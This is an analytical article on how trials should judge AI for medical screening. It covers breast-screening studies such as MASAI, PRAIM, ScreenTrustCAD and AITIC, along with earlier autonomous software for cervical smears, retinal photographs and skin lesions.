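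Warren and colleagues tested Google's algorithm as a second reader, with 22 NHS readers working in pairs to arbitrate the disputed cases, as they would in the clinic. Before arbitration, the first reader and the algorithm together had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later surfaced between screening rounds, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, so the algorithm had lost most of its advantage.

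The arbitrators overruled 93 of the algorithm's correct recalls. Experts had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of these women. For 36 of the 84, the algorithm had pointed to the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject its mark even though the woman had cancer. For another 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. A study of the algorithm's accuracy alone would count all 93 as cancers found.

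Test conditions can also make an algorithm look better than it would in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had a higher average AUC than radiologists in reader studies (0.87 against 0.81). But the AI did no better than radiologists when it was compared with the readings they had made of consecutive women in ordinary screening.

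A threshold chosen on old images may not hold on new ones either. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) set their threshold so that one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and the pair found 4% more. That error was harmless, but an NHS feasibility deployment described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* needed a new threshold. Testing on past cases is still the cheapest way to decide which product deserves a trial. The Stockholm team picked theirs because it had done best in their earlier comparison of three commercial systems.

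### The comparison group

A trial should compare the algorithm with the established method as the programme actually runs it, including the meeting where radiologists settle doubtful cases. Double reading varies between programmes. In Malmö, where radiologists read all the MASAI mammograms, the second reader sees the first reader's opinion, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In Stockholm, neither reader sees the other's opinion. Two readers without AI recalled 2.0% of women in Malmö and 3.8% at 12 German sites in the PRAIM study. Evidence that an algorithm matches double reading in one of these places therefore does not show that it would do so in another. Most American women get only one reader, which Amy Patel, a radiologist at the University of Kansas, gives as a reason for American trials in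 Hall (2026), *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*.

The comparison should also isolate the role that the programme wants to grant, because the same software can have more than one. In the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied software from Vara that did two jobs. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal, and it warned radiologists who were about to clear a highly suspicious one. Among 260,739 women screened with the software, the warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

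Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than it did without AI, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything. This gain can't be credited to rule-out, because it comes from the warnings, which a programme can use while still reading every mammogram. A trial of rule-out therefore needs a comparison group in which radiologists get the same advice but read every mammogram, and none of the large breast-screening studies has had one.

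### Paired, randomised or neither

In a paired trial, both methods read every mammogram, and a woman has further tests if either method leads to a recall. ScreenTrustCAD used this design for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an algorithm from the company Lunit read every mammogram independently, and two radiologists then discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. This let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found. One radiologist and the algorithm found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

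Pairing allows a trial to be much smaller. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports AITIC, a paired trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. The trial compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which the AI cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The table uses counts from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

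| | Double reading found it | Double reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI strategy found it** | 174 | 54 |
| **AI strategy missed it** | 24 | Unknown |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers. The 174 cancers that both methods found don't affect this difference, so chance affects it only through the other 78, and its typical random error is about √78, or 9. A difference of 30 is therefore convincing. It would be weak evidence if the same totals had come from two separate groups of women, because chance would then affect all 426 detections and the typical error would be about √426, or 21.

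Pairing also protects the women, because radiologists still read the mammograms that the algorithm would have cleared. Researchers can therefore test a primary role for the algorithm before any patient depends on it.

The drawback is the table's empty cell, which is for cancers that neither method found. Those cancers count equally against both methods. The 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed will never become interval cancers, because double reading found them and the women had treatment. Dembrower and colleagues therefore accept that their trial can't compare interval cancers between methods.

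A paired trial can also change how people behave. In the Stockholm trial, when only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel of radiologists who discussed it knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. The researchers think this made the panel quicker to dismiss the flag. If so, the trial's results understate what the AI can find. A later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. That would follow if the panel demanded more evidence to recall a woman flagged by the AI.

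In a randomised trial each woman gets only one method, so any cancer she develops later is evidence about that method. MASAI randomised 105,934 women. The hospital's image system assigned them after the radiographer had taken the images, so nobody could steer particular women into one group. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, and each rolled a die before a session to choose the group.

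In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. Lång and colleagues planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5, but the rate was 6.1.

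PRAIM was neither paired nor randomised. Its 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the viewer that showed the AI's output, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, for practical reasons such as the AI viewer's initial lack of a zoom function. This put more of the suspicious mammograms in the group without AI, and the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

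They replaced it with a statistical correction. For each mammogram, they estimated how likely its readers were to use the AI viewer, based on who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the mammogram as normal. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have been read with or without the viewer.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
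| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The correction more than doubled the gain in cancers found and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. The method is sensible, and several alternative analyses gave similar answers, but it works only if the readers' identity and the tag fully explain the choice of viewer. A radiologist who changed viewers after noticing something odd on an image would still distort the result. Randomisation would have made the correction unnecessary. The researchers also ran the analysis with a sham intervention, which should have had no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. The uncertainty range was −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check could have missed a moderate bias.

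### What to count

Cancers found at screening are the easiest outcome to count because the results arrive within months. Finding more cancers helps women only if the extra cancers would otherwise have harmed them. In PRAIM, the corrected detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. In Córdoba, the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers and 10.1% more invasive ones.

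Cancers also differ in how dangerous they are. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding Transpara to the double reading of 15,356 German women's mammograms found 9.5% more cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a hormone-sensitive type that tends to grow slowly. Of the 13 cancers the software missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type that hormone treatment does not help. A programme that found extra slow-growing cancers but missed a similar number of aggressive ones would report a similar detection rate and might do more harm.

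Interval cancers are a better main outcome. They are found between screenings, usually have a worse prognosis, and are the cancers that a screening programme exists to prevent. Deaths would be a better outcome still, but a trial that measured them would need far more women and many more years.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening out of those plus interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. In MASAI it was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) show where the increase came from.

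| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Most of the rise therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so the AI group's larger total needs explaining. Some of the extra cancers are probably of a kind that will be found in the other group at the next screen. Others might never have caused symptoms. The next screening round should help distinguish the two, and Lång told AuntMinnie that the team plans to study it.

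A trial should also measure time saved in minutes. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Skipping those tagged as normal would have spared radiologists 59% of the AI group's mammograms but only about 46% of the reading time.

### How much worse is acceptable

Because no trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be. This limit is called the *non-inferiority margin*. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new method is non-inferior if even the worst difference in that range is within the margin.

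The MASAI trial allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI than without, a margin Lång and colleagues chose by weighing missed cancers against the reading saved. At the usual rate, this would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In the safety analysis, radiologists in the AI group had done 44% less reading.

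The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten. But Hall's article refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancers, and ecancer's presents the 12% as an established effect.

MASAI also needed that favourable gap to pass. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.75 to 1.33, and the trial would have failed to meet its margin. By the standard formula, a method exactly as good as double reading would need a trial of more than 500,000 women to have an 80% chance of passing. Pooling several trials may be the only practical way to reach that number, and ScienceBlog lists others under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

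The studies chose very different margins.

| Study | Outcome | Worst result allowed | Result, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Interval cancers | 20% more | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI and one radiologist | Cancers found | 15% fewer | 4% more (0% to 9% more) |
| PRAIM | Cancers found | 10% fewer | 17.6% more (5.7% to 30.8% more) |
| PRAIM | Recalls | 10% more | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |
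| AITIC | Cancers found | 5% fewer | 15.2% more (6.6% to 24.4% more) |
| AITIC | Recalls | 5% more | 14.8% more (9.0% to 20.6% more) |
| NHS arbitration study | Sensitivity | 5 points lower | 1.2 points higher (0.7 lower to 3.2 higher) |

Dembrower and colleagues based their 15% margin on the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists, reasoning that women already face this much variation depending on who reads their mammogram. But that margin would also let a programme lower its overall sensitivity to that of its weakest readers and call the result non-inferior.

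The same margin can be strict for one measure and very loose for another. Warren and colleagues used five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Two human readers had a specificity of 96.5%, so the margin would have let false recalls rise from 3.5% of healthy women to 8.5%. Specificity was actually slightly higher with AI, so the conclusion stands, but a programme should work out how many women a margin could affect before agreeing to it. It should also keep comparing new software with the original method. If the first version finds 10% fewer cancers than the radiologists did, and each of the next two finds 10% fewer than the version before it, the third finds 27% fewer than the radiologists.

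Even a clearer result from MASAI would not justify giving AI the primary role, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, said in ecancer's report that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". MASAI is good evidence for AI-supported reading, which many Swedish regions have started using, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

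### Following the women the algorithm clears

In a rule-out trial, researchers can find the algorithm's misses only by following the women it cleared. Even if they find none, the result means little unless they followed thousands of women.

Suppose the algorithm misses a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 women it clears. The chance that 3,000 cleared women include no misses is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A perfect record in 3,000 women therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. This is an example of the *rule of three*, under which the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n* after *n* cleared cases without a miss.

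| Women cleared with no misses found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 10 per 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 per 1,000 |

The first row is almost useless in breast screening. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, a programme that cleared 300 women at random would have a 9% chance of clearing none who had cancer.

MASAI's radiologists did read the low-scoring mammograms, and among the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7, they found six cancers, or 0.2 per 1,000. With six misses, the 3 in the rule becomes about 12, so the true rate could be up to 0.4 per 1,000. But this counts only the cancers found by the one radiologist who read each mammogram, knowing the AI had rated it low-risk.

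Including later diagnoses can greatly change an algorithm's measured error rate. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* examines what would have happened in Norway if an algorithm had cleared the 70% of mammograms it rated safest. These included 107 of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, about 0.15 per 1,000 cleared women. They also included 625 interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next round. That was a third of all interval cancers. Counting both groups, about 1 in 1,000 cleared women had cancer, seven times the rate based only on cancers the radiologists found.

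Of the 732 cancers, rule-out would have missed 107 that double reading caught. Two radiologists had also cleared the women with interval cancers, and some of those tumours may have been invisible or not yet present. But once radiologists stop reading these mammograms, the programme can't tell which cancers they would have caught. Those cancers turn up between screens or at the next one, along with cancers that radiologists would have missed too. To measure the difference, the programme needs a comparison group whose mammograms radiologists still read, and it has to follow both groups through the next screening round. That takes about two years in Sweden and three in Britain, and if rule-out is a good idea, women have to wait that long for it.

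The Norwegian figures also supply a missing input to the formula for clearing a mammogram unread, the radiologists' sensitivity for cancers that the algorithm rates as low-risk. The radiologists found 107 of 732 such cancers, or 15%. With the illustrative values used earlier, replacing 75% with 15% raises the threshold for clearing from 1.1 to about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. On those values, a programme would be right to leave this group's mammograms unread, because radiologists find so few of the cancers in it.

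### What happened to the unread mammograms in Córdoba

AITIC is the most direct trial of rule-out so far. Its AI strategy cleared every mammogram with a Transpara score of 1 to 7. Radiologists therefore did not read 19,917 of the 31,301 examinations, which cut their workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, and failed the non-inferiority test. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval, a 9.0% increase, was outside the 5% margin, so the increase was real and the failure wasn't simply due to a small trial. The extra recalls came from how radiologists and the AI handled the mammograms that the AI hadn't cleared, since cleared mammograms go unread and don't lead to recalls.

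The gain in detection also came from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI advice. Of the 24 cancers that only double reading found, 11 were in the unread group, and the radiologists working with the AI had cleared the other 13. If those radiologists had also read the low-scoring mammograms and found the 11, the strategy would have detected 239 cancers instead of 228. Leaving those mammograms unread therefore reduced detection by up to 5%, but the AI advice on the others more than made up for it.

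Whether 11 cancers are too many to miss depends on how much reading it takes to find them. Double reading of the unread group took nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that only one of the two readers had noticed the cancer in 91% of these cases, which suggests that most were faint. The company also compares 11 cancers missed with AI with 54 missed without it. The fair figure for the AI strategy is 24, which includes cancers that radiologists missed after looking at the image, because those women are no better off than women whose images went unread. ScreenPoint states that regulators have not cleared the product for autonomous use.

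Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. That is about 1 cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 unread ordinary mammograms. The second figure matches what MASAI's radiologists found in the same score range with the same version of the software. The numbers are small, but they suggest a programme could consider rule-out for ordinary mammograms sooner than for tomosynthesis.

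The German third-reader study is a reason for caution about which cancers go unread. Under AITIC's cut-off, nobody would have read the mammograms of four of the study's 115 women with cancer, and three of those four had triple-negative tumours. ScreenPoint reports no significant difference in tumour type between the two strategies in Córdoba, but a trial with a few dozen discordant cancers could easily miss a real difference. OncoDaily also notes that the paired design could not assess interval cancers, so the cancers that both strategies missed are still unknown.

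ScreenTrustCAD tested a far bolder version on paper by counting only the AI's readings. The AI would have cleared 94% of women and sent the rest to the two-radiologist discussion. This would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for double reading, and nearly halved the recalls. The result met the margin, but the radiologists in the discussion often had their colleagues' opinions, which they would lose if the AI read alone. Dembrower and colleagues add that such a system should first be able to consider earlier mammograms and current symptoms. In MASAI, about a quarter of recalls among women scoring 1 to 9 were based on symptoms the women had reported, so any rule-out system needs a way to catch these.

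### The evidence each role needs

The fewer people there are to correct an algorithm, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. The trial's design also depends on whose behaviour the algorithm changes. Radiologists who see a score may read differently because of it, and they can't then read the same mammogram as if they hadn't seen it, so testing that role properly takes randomisation. An algorithm's decision to clear a mammogram doesn't depend on how anyone reacts, so a paired trial can measure how many cancers are in the mammograms that would go unread. It can't show how radiologists will perform after months of reading only the harder cases, so it can justify starting rule-out only on a limited scale, with a comparison group still in place.

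The table applies this reasoning to breast screening. Each design is a minimum and assumes that the software has already done well on past mammograms from the same programme.

| Role | Weakest design that can support it | Closest study so far |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check after the readers have decided | Live study without a comparison group, in which specialists review every flag and researchers count added cancers and recalls | The Aberdeen study of Mia |
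| Advice while the radiologist reads | Randomised comparison of reading with and without the advice in ordinary practice | PRAIM, which did not randomise |
| Replacing the second reader | Paired trial with real arbitration, then follow-up for interval cancers | ScreenTrustCAD; the NHS arbitration study used past mammograms |
| Deciding whether one or two radiologists read | Randomised trial with interval cancers as the main outcome | MASAI |
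| Rule-out | Paired trial in which radiologists still read what the algorithm would clear, with a maximum miss rate fixed in advance and follow-up through the next screening round | AITIC, which has no interval-cancer results |
| Deciding every case | Randomised trial that compares interval cancers and advanced cancers, and is large enough for a narrow margin | None |

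## Judging promotions already made: cervical smears, retinal photographs and skin lesions

No breast-screening trial has yet shown what happens to women whose mammograms no human reads, but regulators in other fields have already let software decide alone. In the US, the FDA allowed a machine to clear cervical smears in 1998 and a program to read retinal photographs in 2018. A program for skin cancer gained a European certificate for autonomous use in 2025. Each promotion can be judged by the software's previous role, the evidence the regulator wanted, the limits it set, and what later evidence showed.

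### AutoPap's first job

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb, spread on a glass slide. According to FDA Consumer's *New Devices Aim at Improving Pap Test Accuracy* (1996), a slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, and as few as a dozen may be abnormal. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker who specialises in finding abnormal cells, may examine nearly 100 slides in a day. American laboratories had to reread 10% of slides as a check and usually picked them at random.

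NeoPath's AutoPap began by improving that check. The FDA approved it on 29 September 1995 for smears that a cytotechnologist had already classified as normal, according to the FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996). It measured features such as cell size, shape and density, and chose the 10% to 20% of slides most likely to be abnormal for a second human reading. In a study of more than 4,000 slides, rechecking a random 10% found about one in ten of the abnormal smears that the first reading had missed, while rechecking the 10% chosen by AutoPap found up to half.

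In June 1996 NeoPath applied for a primary role for AutoPap, in which it would screen every slide first and the laboratory would file the least suspicious ones without anyone reading them. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary practice.

The panel had good reason to treat this as a new question, because the recheck study had tested the top of AutoPap's ranking, while clearing slides depends on the bottom. Even in the best result, half of the missed abnormal smears were outside the top tenth, and some could have been among the slides that AutoPap would now clear.

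### The study that won the primary role

NeoPath returned in August 1997 with new data. Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*, describe a paired design, much like the one researchers later used in Córdoba for mammograms. Laboratories first processed every slide in the usual way, with a cytotechnologist's reading and a random 10% recheck. AutoPap then ranked the same slides from most to least suspicious. The least suspicious quarter counted as normal without a reading. Cytotechnologists read the rest with a report of each slide's rank, and reread about 15%, starting from the most suspicious. Where the two methods disagreed, a further review established the right answer.

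The AutoPap method found more abnormal smears and raised fewer false alarms. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* puts the gain at 33% and mentions two possible cancers that technicians had missed. Medtech Insight's *In Brief* says the study data NeoPath submitted covered about 31,500 slides, while Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gives more than 25,000 from five laboratories. Neither article explains the difference, but it might come from slides that the machine could not process or that the researchers excluded.

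The study tested three changes at once: leaving a quarter of the slides unread, showing cytotechnologists the ranks, and targeting the rechecks. Only the last two could have found extra disease, because no one examined the slides in the unread quarter. The study therefore shows that the three changes together worked better than ordinary practice, but not how many abnormal smears were archived unread. It also had no way to count disease that both methods missed.

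This was enough for the panel, which voted 8–0 for approval with conditions on 28 January 1998, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neopath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA approved the new role on 5 May, 23 months after NeoPath applied.

### Limits on what the machine could clear

beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA record, sets out the terms. AutoPap could clear up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully, and it had to send at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories could use it only on conventional smears, and not on slides they had designated as high-risk. That group included women with earlier abnormal results, a diagnosis of human papillomavirus (HPV) or HIV, or bleeding after the menopause.

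The recheck rule made laboratories use part of the time they saved to reread the slides most likely to show disease. For every 1,000 slides, the old routine required 1,000 first readings and about 100 rechecks. The new one required 750 first readings and 150 rechecks, so total readings fell by 18%, less than the 25% fall in first readings.

Laboratories used most of the allowance. *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) reports that a large Kaiser laboratory in California cleared about 20% of smears without anyone looking at them. Its director, Gene Pawlick, credited the machine with finding 53 additional cases of high-grade disease in one year. David Wilbur, who had led the 1998 study, ran a laboratory that also cleared a fifth of its slides without human review.

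The exclusion of high-risk women was less popular. Some users argued that a machine that improves detection should be used for the women who need it most, and one told Titus that high-risk slides were "getting the short end of the stick". The objection is sound for ranking, which can only draw more attention to a high-risk slide. But the machine also cleared slides unread, and doing that in this group would miss more disease because more of the slides contain it. One laboratory ran high-risk slides through the machine for their rank and then had a person read all of them, which was a sensible compromise, though probably outside the terms of the approval.

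By 2006 many European laboratories were also exceeding the 25% cap, clearing as many as 50% of slides, double the share the American study had tested.

### MAVARIC: the assistant failed and the decision-maker passed

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a publicly funded English trial, later tested both kinds of role on the same slides. It analysed 72,837 samples from Greater Manchester, with a third randomised to manual reading alone and two-thirds to both manual and automation-assisted reading. The worse of the two results decided the woman's care, so an abnormality missed by only one method would not leave her untreated. Laboratory staff did not know which slides would get a second reading.

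The trial compared the methods by how much CIN2+ they found. CIN2+ means cervical cancer or precancerous change serious enough to treat, and doctors confirm it from a tissue sample. It is a better outcome measure than the AutoPap study's count of abnormal smears, because many mild abnormalities disappear without treatment.

In assisted reading, software picks out the areas of the slide that look most abnormal and moves a microscope to each in turn. One of the two systems in the trial shows the reader 22 areas and the other, the successor to AutoPap, shows 10, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*. If the reader sees nothing wrong in them, the slide is classed as normal.

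Assisted readers found 8% less CIN2+ than manual readers, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval was 5% less. Their sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower. They read 60% to 80% more slides a day, but once the cost of the equipment was included, finding each case of CIN2+ cost about the same with automation (£2,892) as without it (£2,838). Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing automation.

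The software also marked some slides for "no further review", the use that the FDA approved for AutoPap in 1998. People read these slides anyway, so the researchers could measure what the programme would have missed by leaving them unread. The software marked 22% of slides, and these contained 3.1% of the CIN2+ that the trial detected. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 22%. The trial also included some samples from clinics that investigate abnormal results. Kitchener and colleagues add that the loss would have been below 1% if the programme had cleared only routine screening samples, which supports the FDA's decision to exclude high-risk women.

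The gap between the two methods is a little smaller than it looks, because assisted reading saved more work. Reading 60% to 80% more slides a day means spending about 40% less time on each. Assisted reading lost 8% of the disease for that 40% saving, or 0.2% for each 1% of time saved. Clearing slides lost about 0.14% for each 1% of slides that nobody had to read. Clearing slides has an obvious advantage only when the programme clears just routine samples.

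### Why the same technology gave opposite results

Assisted reading can miss abnormal cells because the software does not show them or because the reader dismisses the ones it shows. Most of the misses in MAVARIC were of the second kind, as the software's help had changed how people read. Many of these misses were low-grade changes that would have led to an HPV test and then to the discovery of more serious disease.

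Several things could explain this. A reader who scans a whole slide may pass abnormal cells many times and needs to recognise them only once, whereas a reader who sees 10 fields has fewer chances. The assisted readers also worked much faster and told the researchers they found the work monotonous. MAVARIC was not designed to separate these causes.

Clearing slides was an easier task for the software because it only had to find a fifth of slides that were plainly normal, rather than recognise every abnormality, and it could pass any doubtful slide to a person. There was also no reader to misjudge what it showed. A limited primary role can therefore be safer than a secondary role that covers every case, if the software rarely errs within those limits and the human step is the less reliable one.

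Software assistance can also improve smear reading. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports on a randomised crossover trial at four Chinese centres in which assistance raised sensitivity from 71.3% to 85.7%, with specificity about the same. The four readers were not experts, so they had more to gain than the staff of a large English laboratory, and the software was more than a decade newer.

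The 3.1% is also a share of detected disease, so it leaves out any CIN2+ that both people and software missed. Researchers in Wales partly filled this gap before the machine's planned introduction there. *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019) compared the machine with manual reading by looking at disease that emerged between screening rounds.

### What became of smear reading

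By then the established method was disappearing. Nearly all cervical cancer starts with HPV, and many programmes now test for the virus first. Laboratories in these programmes prepare a slide only if the HPV test is positive (Rebolj, 2022, *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening*).

This removed most of the work that AutoPap had been good at. AutoPap saved time because the great majority of slides were normal, and an HPV test now clears most women with normal cells before anyone makes a slide. The remaining slides all come from women with HPV, a group much like the one the FDA had told laboratories not to run through the machine. The evidence for AutoPap's earlier use does not cover these slides, even if the software has not changed.

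Newer AI systems for reading slides have gone back to a secondary role. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines them as aids that select areas of interest for a human reader. In Britain, the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, wants the NHS to introduce AI-assisted reading into cervical screening under independent evaluation, with people leading the process and accountable for it. The national screening committee is still assessing the technology.

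### IDx-DR, which started at the top

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, began making decisions on its own when it reached American clinics in 2018, without first being used as a second opinion. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

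Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, summarise the trial behind it, by Abràmoff and colleagues. In 900 patients at primary care clinics, the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. It could grade 96.1% of patients, so about 35 of the 900 would need someone else to examine them. The trial led the FDA to authorise its first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician's interpretation.

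The FDA therefore accepted a different kind of evidence for IDx-DR from what its panel had wanted for AutoPap. NeoPath had to show that its machine did at least as well as laboratories' existing practice, while IDx-DR had to reach a fixed level of accuracy. IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% means that it misses about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, which would be hard to defend if it were replacing a specialist's examination that every patient already had.

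Many patients never have a specialist eye examination. Kim and colleagues report that only about half of the eligible people in Korea receive early screening on schedule. If 100 people with retinopathy need an examination and half attend, even a perfect specialist would find only 50 cases. A program that grades 96% of patients and detects 87% of the disease would find about 84 if everyone had the test during an ordinary clinic visit. On these figures, the specialist finds more cases only if attendance is above 84%.

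ACCESS, a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, tested the part of this argument that depends on attendance. Among young people with diabetes, 100% of those offered the AI test completed their screening, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The 100% is unsurprising because the test took place at the clinic, and that convenience is what the program offers. The trial did not measure whether screening saved anyone's sight, and a test only helps if the people it flags see a specialist. The participants were also younger than the patients covered by the original authorisation, which was limited to people aged 22 and over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

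EyeArt, a later program with European certification, had a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy that needs referral across 30,405 consecutive examinations in England's screening programme. At Stanford, Dow and colleagues had a specialist review the AI's reading and reported a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. The studies used different patients and different definitions of disease, so these much better figures don't show that either system outperforms IDx-DR. Experts disagree about retinal photographs so often that the same AI reading can count as right or wrong depending on who sets the standard. None of these results shows how much a specialist's review would add to IDx-DR.

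Kim and colleagues point out a lasting drawback of starting a program in a primary role. When no clinician reads the photographs, nobody produces the corrections that would reveal the program's errors or help improve it. A clinic that wants those corrections has to pay someone to read the photographs.

### DERM, from second reads to discharge

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, followed the more cautious path. GPs in Britain send people with suspicious moles and other marks to an urgent cancer pathway, where a hospital should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. Staff photograph the mark through a magnifying lens on a smartphone, and DERM assigns it to a type, choosing the more dangerous one if the mark has features of two. A dermatologist reviews anything DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. If DERM labels the mark benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with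 written advice on what to look out for.

In DERM's early NHS use, a dermatologist gave each of these discharges a "second read". DERM now has a European certificate as a Class III medical device, the highest-risk class, and Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make decisions on skin cancer without oversight.

The second reads tested the same decision that DERM would later make alone, whereas AutoPap's first role had not tested the decision it would later make alone. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, had to judge whether these readers were catching cancers or just being careful.

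By its figures, about 6% of people on the urgent pathway have skin cancer. NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%. DERM's specificity is 42% in the company's economic model. The table applies these figures to 10,000 patients to give a rough answer.

| | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 600 | 600 |
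| Cancers missed | 30 | 12 |
| Discharges proposed by DERM | about 3,980 | about 3,980 |
| Discharges a dermatologist reviews | 0 | about 3,980 |
| Discharges overturned | 0 | about 1,600 to 2,000 |

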